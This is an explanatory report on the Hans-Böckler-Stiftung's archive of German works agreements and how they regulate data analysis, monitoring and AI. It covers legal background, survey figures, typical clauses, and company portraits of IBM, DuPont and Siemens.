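# The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's analyses of German works agreements on AI

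## What is the I.M.U. archive of works agreements, and how are its analyses made?

The I.M.U. archive is Germany's largest collection of agreements between employers and their employees' elected representatives. The Institut für Mitbestimmung und Unternehmensführung (I.M.U., the institute for codetermination and corporate governance) in Düsseldorf gathers the agreements, compares them by subject and publishes extracts and commentary for people who have to negotiate their own. More of the agreements cover working time than any other subject. A smaller share covers software, employee data and monitoring, and in recent years the I.M.U. has also published material on AI.

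The institute is part of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation that belongs to the Deutscher Gewerkschaftsbund (DGB), the confederation of German trade unions. In an early volume on workplace agreements, the foundation described its role as research, advice and education. The I.M.U. specialises in codetermination (Mitbestimmung), employees' statutory rights in Germany to take part in decisions on company supervisory boards and in the workplace. It advises and trains the people who exercise those rights. Its sister institutes include the Wirtschafts- und Sozialwissenschaftliches Institut (WSI), which surveys works councils, and the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, which studies labour law.

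The I.M.U. is separate from the similarly named IMU Institut, a research and consulting institute in Stuttgart, but the two work together. The I.M.U.'s fullest treatment of AI agreements is *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* ("Understanding, assessing and limiting AI and algorithmic systems"), by Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024). Jonas Grasy and Bettina Seibold work at the IMU Institut, and Ernesto Klengel works at the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut. The I.M.U., which is in Düsseldorf, edited and published the work. Grasy and Seibold are also paid to advise employee representatives, which gives them access to the negotiators and a professional interest in the negotiators' success. Outside authors are not unusual in this programme. Vitols, for example, was a consultant at the firm wmp consult when writing *Werk- und Dienstverträge* (2019), a volume on contract work.

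### Works councils, works agreements and the right over monitoring technology

A works council (Betriebsrat) is the body that employees of a private establishment, such as a plant, a branch or an office, elect to represent them. The law allows one in any establishment with at least five employees but does not require it, and most small establishments have none. *Betriebsvereinbarungen 2015* (Baumann and Maschke, 2016) cites figures showing that 9% of establishments had a works council in 2014, but that these employed 41% of the workforce. Among establishments with more than 500 employees, 87% in western Germany and 92% in the east had one. Where a matter affects several establishments and needs a uniform rule, a central works council (Gesamtbetriebsrat) negotiates for the whole company, or a group works council (Konzernbetriebsrat) for the whole group. According to Grasy and colleagues, most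 AI systems are dealt with at one of these upper levels.

The works council and the employer record their compromises in a works agreement (Betriebsvereinbarung). Under § 77 of the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz, BetrVG), such an agreement works almost like a law inside the workplace. It applies directly to every employment relationship it covers, even if the employee has never heard of it, and nobody may depart from it to the employee's disadvantage. If an employee's contract has worse flexitime terms than the works agreement, the works agreement prevails for as long as it runs. An informal understanding between the two sides has no such force. Works agreements may not regulate what unions and employers usually settle in collective agreements, unless the collective agreement allows it. In the public sector, a staff council (Personalrat) takes the place of the works council,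 under separate federal and state laws, and its agreements with the employer are called service agreements (Dienstvereinbarungen).

A works council's influence over what goes into an agreement depends largely on whether it can force the employer to reach one. On many subjects it cannot, and an agreement on those is often, as Baumann and Maschke put it, a barter. On the subjects listed in § 87(1) BetrVG, the works council has a codetermination right, so the employer may not act without its consent. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board (Einigungsstelle) decides, and its ruling takes the place of an agreement. Agreements on these subjects also normally continue to apply after one side terminates them, until a new rule replaces them.

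For AI, the most important item on that list is no. 6, which covers the introduction and use of technical devices meant to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees. The Federal Labour Court has long held that this includes any device objectively capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer bought it for, although a literal reading would cover little more than cameras and time clocks. A customer service program that records who closed which case, and when, is covered even if no manager ever looks at the log. Most workplace software keeps records of this kind and therefore needs the works council's consent, as do AI systems that process data about identifiable employees. Because the right applies to performance and behaviour monitoring (Leistungs- und Verhaltenskontrolle), many agreements on technology focus on logs, analyses and access to data, when the works council's real worry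 may be something else.

Many works councils supplement this case-by-case right with a framework agreement, which sets general rules and a procedure for all IT systems. Baumann and Maschke class framework agreements on information and communication technology as voluntary. An employer still has a reason to sign one, because a fixed procedure often makes it simpler to deal with each new system.

The Works Council Modernisation Act (Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz) of June 2021 added AI to the BetrVG by name, in three places:

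- Under § 80(3), a works council that has to assess the introduction or use of AI may call in an expert without first having to show that it needs one. The employer bears the cost.
- Under § 90, the employer's duty to inform and consult the works council about planned working procedures and workflows expressly includes the use of AI.
- Under § 95(2a), the works council's rights over guidelines for selecting staff also apply when AI draws up the guidelines or helps to do so. (Grasy and colleagues cite § 95(1) here; the added clause is § 95(2a).)

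The Act did not change § 87(1) no. 6, so works councils' strongest means of influencing AI is still a rule about monitoring technology, written long before the systems they now apply it to.

### How an agreement becomes a published extract

No authority in Germany registers works agreements, so the I.M.U. has to ask for them. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Wissen nutzen, Wissen teilen* ("Using knowledge, sharing knowledge"), an information sheet for works and staff councils, invites them to send in their agreements by e-mail. The foundation's *Praxisbeispiele KI* is a second appeal, specifically for agreements on the introduction and use of AI. Submission is voluntary. The published material is free to anyone who registers, so a works council that sends in its agreement helps other councils but gains little beyond the general stock of examples.

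Both appeals include a promise of confidentiality, which is necessary because an agreement on software can reveal which systems a company runs, what they record and what management conceded in the negotiations. The archive sorts its documents into eleven subject clusters. The I.M.U. has authors evaluate the agreements on a theme, and they then publish passages without the parties' names, with commentary on how different workplaces have solved the same problem.

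Because the extracts are anonymous, outside readers see a clause without the rest of the agreement. A clause that forbids using log data to assess performance, for example, may have an exception two pages later. Readers also cannot tell which agreements the author left out. The method allows the publication of texts that companies would otherwise keep private, but the author chooses the extracts.

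The I.M.U. does not offer model agreements. According to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's information sheet, this is because the chemical industry has different requirements from a public authority, and the staff council of a care home asks different questions from the works council of a manufacturer. Other bodies close to the unions see this differently. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026), published by a joint office of the Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall, provides a complete annotated model, from the preamble to the notice period, and a method for adapting it to the individual workplace.

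The I.M.U. publishes in several formats, which use the archive in different ways. A thematic analysis compares many agreements on one subject. *Zeitwirtschaftssysteme* (Böker 2010), on time-recording systems, belongs to an older book series of this type, whose title refers to analysis and recommendations. A 2020 analysis compares how about 30 IT agreements deal with data analysis and monitoring. A practice example (Beispiel aus der Praxis) documents a negotiated compromise in anonymised extracts, with comments from works council members, union officials and other experts.

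A portrait (Porträt) describes an agreement's starting point, its aims and the negotiations with the employer, and usually names the company. For the AI portraits, Grasy and colleagues interviewed works council members, their advisers and union representatives, and read the agreements, declarations and internal publications. Their list of interviewees includes no managers, so when one of these portraits reports that an employer accepts a procedure or that a rule works well, that judgement comes from the works council's side.

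The series *Mitbestimmungspraxis* ("codetermination practice") publishes many kinds of analysis, so readers can't tell from the series title whether an issue is based on dozens of agreements or on a few companies. Issue 24, by Heidemann (2019), is a trend report on further training in works and service agreements. Issue 59, by Grasy and colleagues, contains four company portraits, a comparison and a chapter on the law.

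The difference matters particularly for AI. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's catalogue *Veröffentlichungen ab 2019* (publications since 2019) lists eleven items under AI and algorithmic systems: two issues of *Mitbestimmungspraxis*, four portraits, four practice examples and a video. Issue 59 collects the same four portraits. Two of the practice examples deal with large commercial software packages, SuccessFactors for personnel management and Office 365, and a third deals with software robots that carry out routine office tasks. There is therefore a good deal less evidence on agreements written for AI than the number of titles suggests.

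### Size, history and what the collection can show

The foundation was evaluating agreements before the archive took its present form. In the early volume already mentioned, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung reported that it had a stock of about 4,500 agreements and had evaluated more than 1,500 of them. Heidemann's *Weiterentwicklung von Mitbestimmung im Spiegel betrieblicher Vereinbarungen*, a book priced in Deutschmarks, used more than 1,600 agreements to trace how codetermination was changing. The WSI (2018) reported that systematic documentation began in 2000 and that the archive held over 17,000 documents, which is the latest available figure but is eight years old.

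Baumann and Maschke published a breakdown of the archive by subject as of 1 January 2016. Their counts add up to 16,514 documents. Working time was the largest category with 3,954, followed by technology and communications with 2,481, or 15% of the total. AI had no category of its own. The counts include agreements that have since expired, and nobody can determine how many are still in force.

It is impossible to say exactly how well the collection represents German practice, because the total number of works agreements in Germany is unknown and there is no register from which to draw a sample. Baumann and Maschke, one of whom ran the archive, state that it is not representative. A document reaches the archive in Düsseldorf only if the workplace has a works council, the works council has won a written agreement, and someone there knows the foundation and is willing to share the text. This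 probably favours large workplaces with good union contacts, as well as agreements that their negotiators are proud of, since few people volunteer a bad compromise as an example to others.

To find out how common works agreements are, Baumann and Maschke use the WSI's works council survey, which has run since 1997, alongside the archive. The 2015 wave covered 4,125 works councils and is representative of all establishments with a works council and at least 20 employees. Of these establishments, 93.8% had at least one works agreement. The average number was 19, ranging from about ten in establishments with fewer than 50 employees to about 60 in those with more than 2,000. The WSI also read out a list of 28 subjects to 2,007 of the works councils. Data protection was the most common subject, with 63.7% having an agreement on it, followed by working-time accounts at 63.5%. More than a quarter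 of the data protection agreements dated from 2014 or later.

The survey and the archive do not match well where they overlap. In the survey, 41.8% of establishments had agreements on health and safety and 38.2% had agreements on company social benefits. The archive held 664 documents on health and safety but 1,475 on social benefits and social policy. This comparison is rough, because the categories differ somewhat and one establishment can have several agreements on the same subject, but it is reason enough not to assume that the archive's proportions hold for Germany as a whole.

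The survey has the opposite weakness, because it does not record what the agreements say. A works council that answers "yes" to data protection may have a two-page policy or detailed rules on every log file. The archive holds the wording, so it can show that a particular clause exists and that at least one employer signed it. This is useful to a works council whose management calls the same demand unrealistic. But the archive can't be used to estimate how many employers have accepted such a clause. If ten of 30 analysed agreements contain a rule, ten sets of negotiators accepted it, but it does not follow that a third of German workplaces have one.

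Neither source provides much evidence about whether anyone follows the rules. Baumann and Maschke warn that an agreement can exist without the parties carrying it out, and that some working arrangements are never put into a written agreement. The portraits provide more evidence because people were asked how the rules are applied, but each portrait covers a single company, and most of the accounts come from one party to the agreement.

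### How common are agreements on AI?

The newest figure comes from outside the foundation. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, report on a telephone survey by the Weizenbaum-Institut, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin. In 2025 the institute interviewed managers in 440 establishments with works councils, and in 233 of them also a works council member. Thirty-one of these 233 works councils, or 13%, reported an agreement specifically on AI, up from four out of 224, or 2%, a year earlier. General IT rules that also cover AI were more common, and their share rose from 25% to 37%.

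Among the 160 establishments that took part in both years, the number with an AI agreement rose from two to twelve, so changing samples don't explain the increase. The exact share is less certain, because with 233 interviews, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere between about 9% and 18%. In 2025, 28% of the works councils also reported disagreement with managers about what counts as AI, which makes it harder to distinguish an AI agreement from an ordinary one on software.

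The survey's choice of establishments matters more. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack left out those with fewer than 50 employees, deliberately included many large ones, and concentrated on manufacturing, energy and those services where they expected AI to be useful. In this sample, 62% of establishments regularly used at least one AI application. Böckler Impuls (2026), the foundation's research bulletin, reports that only about a tenth of the private establishments in the WSI's own surveys of 2023 and 2025 had introduced AI in that period. Each of those surveys covered about 3,700 workplaces. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since the Weizenbaum interviewers asked about concrete applications one by one. But if AI is that much rarer across all workplaces with a works council, the share with an agreement on it is probably well below 13%, though the bulletin gives no figure for agreements.

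The share of councils dealing with a subject is also not a good guide to how many establishments have an agreement on it. In preliminary, unweighted results from the 2025 WSI survey, Ahlers and Blank (2025) found that 79% of works and staff councils were dealing with digitalisation. Ten years earlier, 83% were dealing with health and safety, but only 42% of establishments had an agreement on it.

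The share with an AI agreement was rising fast, so it is presumably higher now than in 2025. But the older figure is more relevant to the I.M.U.'s four AI portraits, which date from 2022 and 2023, before the Weizenbaum survey found AI agreements in just 2% of a sample tilted towards large, AI-using establishments. The companies in the portraits were early movers with experienced works councils, so their results are a poor guide to what an average works council can expect.

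## What rules do the analysed agreements set for data analysis, monitoring and AI?

Most of the clauses the I.M.U. has published on data analysis and monitoring come from agreements about ordinary office and personnel software, because agreements on AI were rare when it began to study them. In *Machine Learning Anwendungen in der betrieblichen Praxis* ("Machine learning applications in workplace practice"), Andree Thieltges (2020), a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, examined 29 works and service agreements from the archive that regulate how an employer may evaluate data. He asked which of their rules would also work for machine learning, meaning software that derives its own rules from data. He found no agreement on AI models or machine learning when he made his selection, so he used agreements on systems that could in principle carry out such analyses.

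Thieltges prints extracts from 20 of the 29 agreements, three of them in public administration. The years in their archive codes run from 2013 to 2018, and 17 of the 20 are from before 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Employers signed these clauses, but not the extensions Thieltges suggests, which he developed partly in three workshops with more than 50 works council members in May 2019. He calls the whole exercise a work in progress.

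Companies have long based decisions on key figures that describe the current situation, whereas machine learning produces forecasts. Thieltges gives the example of a company with high staff turnover that wants to cut its training costs. It feeds all its employee data, including who has resigned, into an algorithm that calculates how likely others are to leave. An employee could miss out on training because of a pattern in former colleagues' data, without any manager having looked at that employee's work. Rules about who may see which report are not well suited to preventing this.

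### Scope and permitted purposes

If an agreement does not define what counts as evaluating data, the employer can treat a new kind of analysis as outside the agreement. One public authority and its staff council listed the steps they meant as storing, transmitting, evaluating and deleting data, and counted linking data as evaluation. At a chemical company, the parties defined an evaluation as a summary of data that goes beyond viewing, editing or printing it. That definition fits a report on a department, but it is less clear that it covers a score for one employee, which is a forecast rather than a summary.

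Scope is also a problem when an agreement covers only one product. Bargmann (2023), in *IT mitbestimmen in dynamischen Unternehmenswelten* ("Codetermining IT in dynamic companies"), gives the example of a company with one works agreement on its SAP business software and another on its sales system. Each applies only while the data stay in that system. Once an analysis tool such as Microsoft's Power BI combines data from both systems, neither agreement covers the result, and Bargmann knew of no mature example of a rule that would.

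Purpose clauses limit what the employer may do with data it already has. The strictest one that Thieltges quotes comes from a bank, which may evaluate employee data only to meet legal or supervisory requirements and may not stockpile data. In his view, the ban on stockpiling practically rules out data mining, the automated search for patterns in large data collections, because data mining usually needs continuous access to such a collection. A business services firm has a similar rule for SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. An annex lists every permitted evaluation of personal data, with its purpose, data fields, filters and recipients, and the employer must prevent evaluations with other programs.

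Other purposes are so broad that they permit nearly everything. A publishing company's framework agreement allows evaluations of individuals, and of groups of fewer than five, for "business analysis" as long as they don't serve to monitor performance or behaviour. Thieltges points out that the employer could track and score employees as part of such "business analysis". A vehicle manufacturer's agreement on a personnel system names "freedom from contradiction" as an aim, which assumes that someone has tested the system's method and found it sound.

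Even a narrow purpose clause is hard to apply to a system that looks for patterns on its own, because nobody can say what a pattern can be used for until the system has found it. If a model improves by taking in more and more data, its purpose is never finally fulfilled, so a rule that ends processing once the purpose is fulfilled may never apply. Thieltges suggests giving the works council a general right to object to the use of the results, or excluding such systems altogether. He also recommends the bank's rule that any change of purpose affecting employee data needs the works council's consent.

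### Monitoring, and data that seem anonymous

A publishing company's agreement contains a typical ban on monitoring performance and behaviour: "Office 365 is not used to monitor employees or record their performance." A brokerage went further and agreed not to use its insurance claims program to compare employees.

These bans restrict what the employer does with information, but the software still produces it. Under a transport company's agreement, Office 365 analyses e-mails, calendars and files to suggest documents and contacts, and only the employee may see the suggestions. Thieltges notes that the clause denies the employer access to the suggestions but not to the data behind them, which reveal who works with whom. If a manager with legitimate access to a report uses it to judge somebody's performance, the works council will also find it hard to prove a breach. Where a system makes this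 possible, Thieltges advises works councils to consider making the results subject to their consent, and to secure a veto over AI evaluations.

Most of the protection in these agreements depends on whether data are personal. Personal data refer to a particular individual, while person-relatable data (personenbeziehbare Daten) can identify someone only when combined with other information. The GDPR does not cover data that cannot identify anyone in either way, and employers can largely use them as they like. But combining enough of these harmless data by machine may still identify people. Böckler Impuls (2020), in a summary of the analysis, gives the example of anonymised time records, which show fairly exactly who worked when, where and how much once they are linked to the log files of individual computers.

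A software company's agreement covers a data lake, a store that continuously takes in data from different sources. The company may not combine the data in the lake to identify a person, or merge them with data from elsewhere for a new evaluation. The parties also agreed that data need not be anonymised before entering the lake, because it contains no personal data. Thieltges approves of the first clause and criticises the second, but discusses them separately, although they have the same archive code. He objects that the lake keeps growing until identification becomes possible at some point, and he expects that anonymising the data would at best slow this down.

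The chemical company may always run anonymised evaluations that cover at least seven employees. This minimum stops a manager from working out one person's figures from a tiny team's average, but it gives little protection against software that can combine several such groups with other data.

### Access, deletion and information for employees

Access rules limit results to people who need them. At one transport group, an annex specifies which level of management may see which evaluation from the personnel system. At a publishing company, only system administrators may view log files, and the works council can get the administrators' names on request. Anyone there who learns something they should not have must keep it confidential.

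Roles of this kind suit finished reports, but they don't limit which data the software may combine to produce a report or bind the software's supplier. Some agreements therefore have rules on passing data on. The transport group may connect its personnel system to another one only if the other system has its own works agreement, the data stay within the limits of the existing agreement, or the group works council has approved the connection. In a business services group, a subsidiary that processes employee data for another may not use the data for its own purposes. Thieltges thinks this matters because a service provider could otherwise mine the data and sell the results back to the employer.

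Deletion rules limit how far back an employer can look. A postal company's systems delete log data automatically after a month at most, unless the law or another agreement with the works council provides otherwise. One publisher has to delete personal data in Office 365 when it no longer needs them, but no deadline is set. The vehicle manufacturer's deletion schedule does not apply to aggregated data and evaluations, so these stay available after the individual records are deleted. Thieltges wants deletion periods for aggregated data too. None of the extracts covers models already trained on the records, and deleting the records afterwards would not undo that training.

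Employees can only object to an analysis if they know about it. One public authority has to tell any employee who asks, "truthfully and completely", what data it holds on them, including the names and contents of the data fields and the type, purpose and time of use. This works well for a database, but for a forecast it leaves out the most important part, which is how the software got from the fields to the result. The authority also has to inform affected employees from the planning stage onwards, with the staff council present, and let them suggest improvements. Thieltges would add an explanation of how employees can object to the planned data collection.

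He quotes no clause on training employees. In Bargmann's study, Procter & Gamble guarantees its employees regular courses, some of them in person. All four organisations in the study promise training that covers the processes behind a system as well as how to operate it. Regular courses make more sense than a single session at the launch when software keeps changing.

### Updates and breaches

Cloud software changes after the works council has approved it. According to Bargmann, suppliers have replaced occasional new versions with continuous updates, and customers now usually have to deal with two version changes a year for each application. The supplier decides exactly what will change only a few weeks beforehand and tells only the customer's system administrators. This is awkward for the works council because it negotiates with the employer, who no longer decides when the software changes.

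The chemical company found a workable compromise for its personnel software. The employer may accept updates that only improve things like security, stability or ease of use, provided they change no functions and process no additional personal data. If the supplier makes other changes, the company may keep using the software while the works council exercises its rights, but it may not use anything it learns in the meantime to justify measures such as a warning or dismissal. The employer needs the central works council's consent before making changes itself. These rules only work if somebody notices a change, and a model that keeps learning could rate employees differently from one month to the next without any new function, category of data or release note.

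The SharePoint agreement has the toughest rules on breaches in the collection. The employer has to delete improperly obtained data, reverse any measure based on them and remedy the resulting disadvantages. In case of doubt, it also has to prove that it obtained the data properly, which is particularly useful where the works council can't check how a system works. Two of the agreements also forbid using such data in court, but this ban has lost much of its value because the Federal Labour Court held in June 2023, in a case about video surveillance, that works agreements cannot bar courts from considering evidence.

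A works council can't discipline a manager who breaks the rules, either, but it can check whether the employer complies and demand information. The sanctions also depend on somebody being able to trace a decision back to the data, and an employee who never gets a place on a training course may not know that a forecast was involved.

### What to do about opaque systems

Thieltges also discusses errors that the older agreements barely address. If a company trains a recruitment model on its current top performers, and most of them are light-skinned men between 28 and 35, the model will probably favour similar applicants. He recommends that the parties document the data sources and the criteria for cleaning and combining data, and that they keep checking the model, possibly through a committee with equal numbers from both sides.

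Such checks require some knowledge of the method, which suppliers often treat as a trade secret. One works council in the property sector has a right to inspect all system documents, but for standard software it gets only the manufacturer's usual description. Thieltges strongly advises against agreements on systems whose method nobody can explain in concrete terms. An independent expert could examine the method under a duty of secrecy, but the supplier has to agree, so the employer would need to settle this in the contract before buying.

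Another option, which he takes from the researchers Krafft and Zweig, is to ignore the system's method and check how often its results are wrong and whether they disadvantage particular groups. But few works councils have the time or programming skills for this, and nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

Taken literally, the advice against agreements on opaque systems would now rule out agreements on almost every large language model, since even the developers can't fully trace how a model arrives at an answer. Refusing to sign doesn't necessarily keep a system out, because the employer can go to the conciliation board. Thieltges partly anticipated the difficulty, concluding that where suppliers themselves can no longer follow their algorithms, it may only be possible to control the output.

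### Software robots and factory systems

Two anonymised practice examples from 2023 by Grasy and Seibold deal with particular kinds of automation. No. 19 is about software robots for routine office tasks. According to IG Metall's *Robotic-Process-Automation (RPA)* (2019), the robots work through the company's existing programs and user interfaces, so they need no specially built connection. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung says the example covers principles for using the robots and the protection of employees' data and personality rights.

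A simple robot follows fixed steps, so a list of permitted purposes can fully describe what it does, but such a list can't fully describe a system that learns. An agreement's scope is harder to settle, because employees can now build such automations themselves. Bargmann writes about these "citizen developers", who work outside the IT department and use tools such as Microsoft's Power Automate. The tools themselves cause few problems, but an employee may build personal data into an app, and the works council usually doesn't hear about it.

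Practice example No. 21 deals with automated decisions that use AI in a manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that controls production in a factory. According to IG Metall's *Netzwerk MES* (2022), such systems can set the order of jobs, link logistics and plan staffing automatically. The example's title refers to the effects on work (Arbeitsfolgen), which are distinct from surveillance. Software that decides who works where, and on what, affects employees even if no manager uses its data to assess them, so a ban on monitoring would leave much of the problem unaddressed. IG Metall also warns that employers mostly introduce these systems piece by piece and without labelling them clearly. A works council may therefore approve several modules that look harmless before it realises what they can do together.

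The same issue arises outside factories. The portrait *Mitbestimmte Digitalisierung von Service- und Montagetätigkeiten* (Seibold and Mugler, 2024) describes how the central works council at the lift company TK Aufzüge had to deal with software that can schedule field staff and organise and evaluate customers' orders in real time.

### Regulating the procedure

When systems change faster than the parties can rewrite their agreements, it makes sense for the agreements to regulate how the parties deal with each change. Some older agreements already did this. In one business services group, the employer has to inform the group works council when it plans, selects, introduces or changes a system, and always before it decides to buy one. A checklist covers the system's aims, uses and effects on work, and the two sides discuss their experience with the agreement at least every two years. A publisher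 and its works council agreed to negotiate the rules for Office 365 while it was being introduced, with the employer paying for legal and technical experts.

Bargmann shows how four large organisations have turned this into a standard process. Because their framework agreements permanently settle matters such as monitoring, data protection, training and accessibility, the parties negotiate only the exceptions for each system, and the works council spends the time it saves on following the introduction itself. The four versions differ:

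- Deutsche Telekom's agreement sets criteria for "good IT". The parties handle each system by means of a system profile (Steckbrief), a standard questionnaire, in a digital project management system.
- The city-state of Hamburg has a kit of ready-made clauses, which the parties combine as each system requires. Under a special legal provision, the unions negotiate there alongside the staff councils. Outside experts can test whether a system is accessible and usable.
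- Schaeffler, an automotive and industrial supplier, has general rules for a large number of systems and a supplementary agreement on who has to involve the works council and how. The process is tied to the company's record of its data processing.
- Procter & Gamble regulates functions, such as digital communication, instead of named products, so that a new version does not make the rules obsolete.

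This helps with the number of systems, which Bargmann says works councils can hardly cope with. It helps less with software that learns, because a profile describes a system at one moment and is soon out of date unless the employer has to revise it. Bargmann also raises a problem that this does not solve. Security software has to process every employee's data in the background, and no technical setting can prevent that data from being suitable for monitoring. As with the AI portraits, the interviewees came from the employees' side, so the evidence that the procedures save time comes from that side too.

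Some companies add a separate agreement on digitalisation. *Digitalisierungsvereinbarung und gute Arbeit* (Bargmann 2023) describes a business services group that did so at almost the same time as it updated its IT framework agreement. The update mainly concerned data protection.

### Generative AI and the public sector

The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's summary of the 2024 *Mitbestimmungspraxis* issue on AI describes ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as new challenges that go beyond familiar IT codetermination, and presents the four company portraits as first approaches. As of December 2025, the AI section of the foundation's publication list contained no analysis of agreements on generative AI and none devoted to public-sector service agreements on AI. The published material on public employers consists mainly of Thieltges's extracts from three authorities and the Hamburg portrait, all of which concern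 IT in general.

The foundation still has too few agreements to analyse and is appealing for AI agreements, including service agreements. Until it publishes some, works and staff councils can borrow the older rules on purposes, logs and access, but these do not cover everything that generative AI involves. For example, none of the extracts from 2013 to 2018 has a clause comparable to the one on labelling AI-generated content in Ranft and Wannöffel's model agreement.

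## How did IBM, DuPont, Siemens and Heidelberg Materials regulate AI?

The four companies in the I.M.U.'s AI portraits regulated AI in very different ways. IBM's German holding company signed a framework agreement on AI. DuPont's German subsidiary agreed to keep AI out of its personnel system. Siemens describes AI systems on a standard form that is not based on a works agreement, and Heidelberg Materials, a building materials group, applies its existing software procedure to AI. The IBM and DuPont portraits date from 2022 and the other two from 2023.

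Grasy and colleagues interviewed only people from the employees' side for the portraits, and those of DuPont and Heidelberg Materials quote just one person each. The researchers could check the texts to see what the agreements contain, but they had no interviews with employers about their motives. DuPont's works council believes it won the exclusion of AI because management was in a hurry, but a manager might have replied that the company never planned to use those functions in Germany. Grasy and colleagues also conclude that all four employers accept their works councils, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of Siemens, where management resisted a general agreement on AI.

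### IBM: five risk categories

In 2019 IBM wanted to introduce software worldwide that suggests pay rises to managers. *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Seibold and Grasy 2022) describes how the group works council in Germany, where the holding has about 7,000 employees, struggled to negotiate a pilot agreement on the software. The works council realised that many more such systems would follow and decided that it needed a framework agreement on AI, like the one it already had on IT.

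To prepare, IBM's works council collected the company's public promises and the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an IBM employee had helped to write. Management could hardly object to demands that included quotations from its own global chief executive. IBM also had a commercial motive that few other employers share. It sells AI and wanted to show German customers how to introduce it with a works council's consent.

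Under the resulting agreement of 2020, the works council assigns each AI system to one of five categories. Some of the examples below come from *Chancen nutzen, Risiken abwägen* (Remers 2023), a presentation by the works council's chair.

| Category | Risk to employees | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Systems that do not monitor performance or behaviour | Review and entry in a list on the intranet |
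| 2 | Low | Information that goes only to the employee and their manager | Review and entry in a list on the intranet |
| 3 | Medium | Career planning, pay recommendations (categories 3 and 4) | Detailed rules in a minuted note or a longer agreement |
| 4 | High | As for category 3 | Detailed rules, and the ethics council must advise |
| 5 | Very high | Systems that decide on individual personnel measures | Ban |

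The works council bases its assessment on a questionnaire that the employer must answer. If the two sides cannot agree, they go to a conciliation board whose chair they have already chosen. Management resisted category 5 for a long time because it amounts to a ban. Even a permitted system comes very close to a forbidden one if a manager accepts every pay recommendation it makes.

Employees can use a feedback loop (Regelkreis) to challenge a system's recommendations. They can take a doubtful recommendation to their manager, the personnel department, the works council or, in critical cases, the ethics council. They can also report nonsensical suggestions to the team that runs the system, which should use the reports to improve it. If a recommendation is obviously wrong, they have a right to correction. Employees need to know what the system does to use these options, so the agreement specifies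 what IBM must tell them for each category. For the riskier categories, IBM must explain this in plain language, which Seibold and Grasy describe as very demanding in practice.

The ethics council has members from the personnel and data protection departments, the works council and the representatives of severely disabled employees, plus three IBM experts. It checks recommendations, presses for corrections and mediates in disputes. The services union ver.di would like to add an outsider, because all the members belong to IBM. The ethics council only advises, so the works council still relies on its codetermination right over monitoring technology to stop a system.

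By November 2022 IBM had introduced no higher-risk AI in Germany, so it had not yet applied the stricter rules, and the ethics council had mostly discussed AI in theory. In September 2023 Remers reported that there was still no critical AI in use. The agreement therefore shows that an employer was willing to sign a ban on automated personnel decisions, but not that the procedure works. It may have discouraged managers from proposing risky systems. The pay software would fall into category 3 or 4, but neither Remers nor the portrait explains what happened to it.

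### DuPont: no AI in the personnel system

DuPont has about 2,000 employees in Germany, and its US head office largely decides which software they use. When the company chose Workday, a widely used personnel management system, the central works council had about six months before the planned launch. The council rarely hires outside help, but this time it brought in a lawyer and two technology consultants. The consultants, who do the same kind of work as the portrait's writers, suggested the rules on AI.

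Under the agreement, Workday may not make automated decisions or suggestions in personnel administration. DuPont may not use AI in reports on personal data or to preselect applications, including internal ones. Employees enter their skills voluntarily. The works council was worried that an algorithm would rate a complete profile above an incomplete one, regardless of the person's abilities.

DuPont's works council receives a log every three months of who has retrieved which lists, so that it can check how managers use the system. It can ask to see any list or report and, if the purpose is unclear, asks the person who retrieved it what it was for. Managers have reportedly become more cautious as a result. But the company has no technical locks to stop people from combining data fields improperly, so the works council may not learn of a breach until months later.

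The employer also has to submit updates to the works council for approval six weeks in advance. If the two sides disagree, they can halt the update, and the works council is prepared to go to court. This is a strong right, but cloud suppliers may settle an update's details too late for the employer to meet the deadline.

After a year, the works council was happy with the agreement and with Workday. It had left out a clause on evaluating the agreement, partly because it had won such good terms under time pressure and presumably did not want to reopen them. Its chair, Rolf Menke, advises other works councils to look for useful AI functions as well as harmful ones. According to the portrait, they should also expect a conflict lasting a year and a half.

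### Siemens: a form without an agreement

The dispute at Siemens began with software that assessed apprentices and sorted them into "suitable" and "not suitable". The central works council suspected that the software used AI. Management denied this, wanted to limit the term "AI" to self-learning systems, and on that basis also disputed the works council's right to a say. Management later had to admit that nobody had looked into the question closely and that it had gladly accepted the manufacturer's assurance.

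The works council set up a special committee on AI that included people with experience of complex statistics. It found allies in the company's AI Lab, a development department whose head had devised the AI Card to document AI products. The works council wanted the card to cover ethical questions too and to be used throughout the company. The personnel department eventually accepted this.

An AI Card has 14 headings, which Grasy and colleagues group into three blocks:

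- **The product and its supplier.** The first block covers what the application does, who provides it and which algorithms it uses. It also covers the training data, the criteria by which the software decides, how often its answers are correct and how the developers tested it.
- **Its use at Siemens.** Here the card records whether the system forecasts, classifies or automates something, and whether its data come from employees or customers. Other questions concern the human decision it supports, the number of people affected and the skills users need. The card also distinguishes between a demo, a proof of concept, a pilot and a full roll-out, which gives the works council a rough idea of how permanent the system is.
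- **Ethics and risk.** The last block deals with performance measures, distortions in the data, possible misuse and manipulative design. It also records what nobody should use the system for, how people can correct automatic decisions, which risks remain and whether the system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

The card is meant to involve the works council earlier. Previously, Siemens bought software first, then the data protection officer examined it and the works council went through a checklist. By then it was too late to change what the software could do. With AI, the supplier or the company may have used employee data for training before anyone asks the works council.

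Siemens used the cards without a works agreement because the people who wanted them do not negotiate with the works council. The AI Lab and IT managers agreed that AI needed a new process, but the personnel department, which is responsible for codetermination, did not consider the subject urgent. One works council member expected no agreement until EU law forced the issue. Both sides could use the cards in the meantime, but the works council cannot enforce them as it could a works agreement. A completed card also only provides information, so someone still has to decide what to do about a bad answer.

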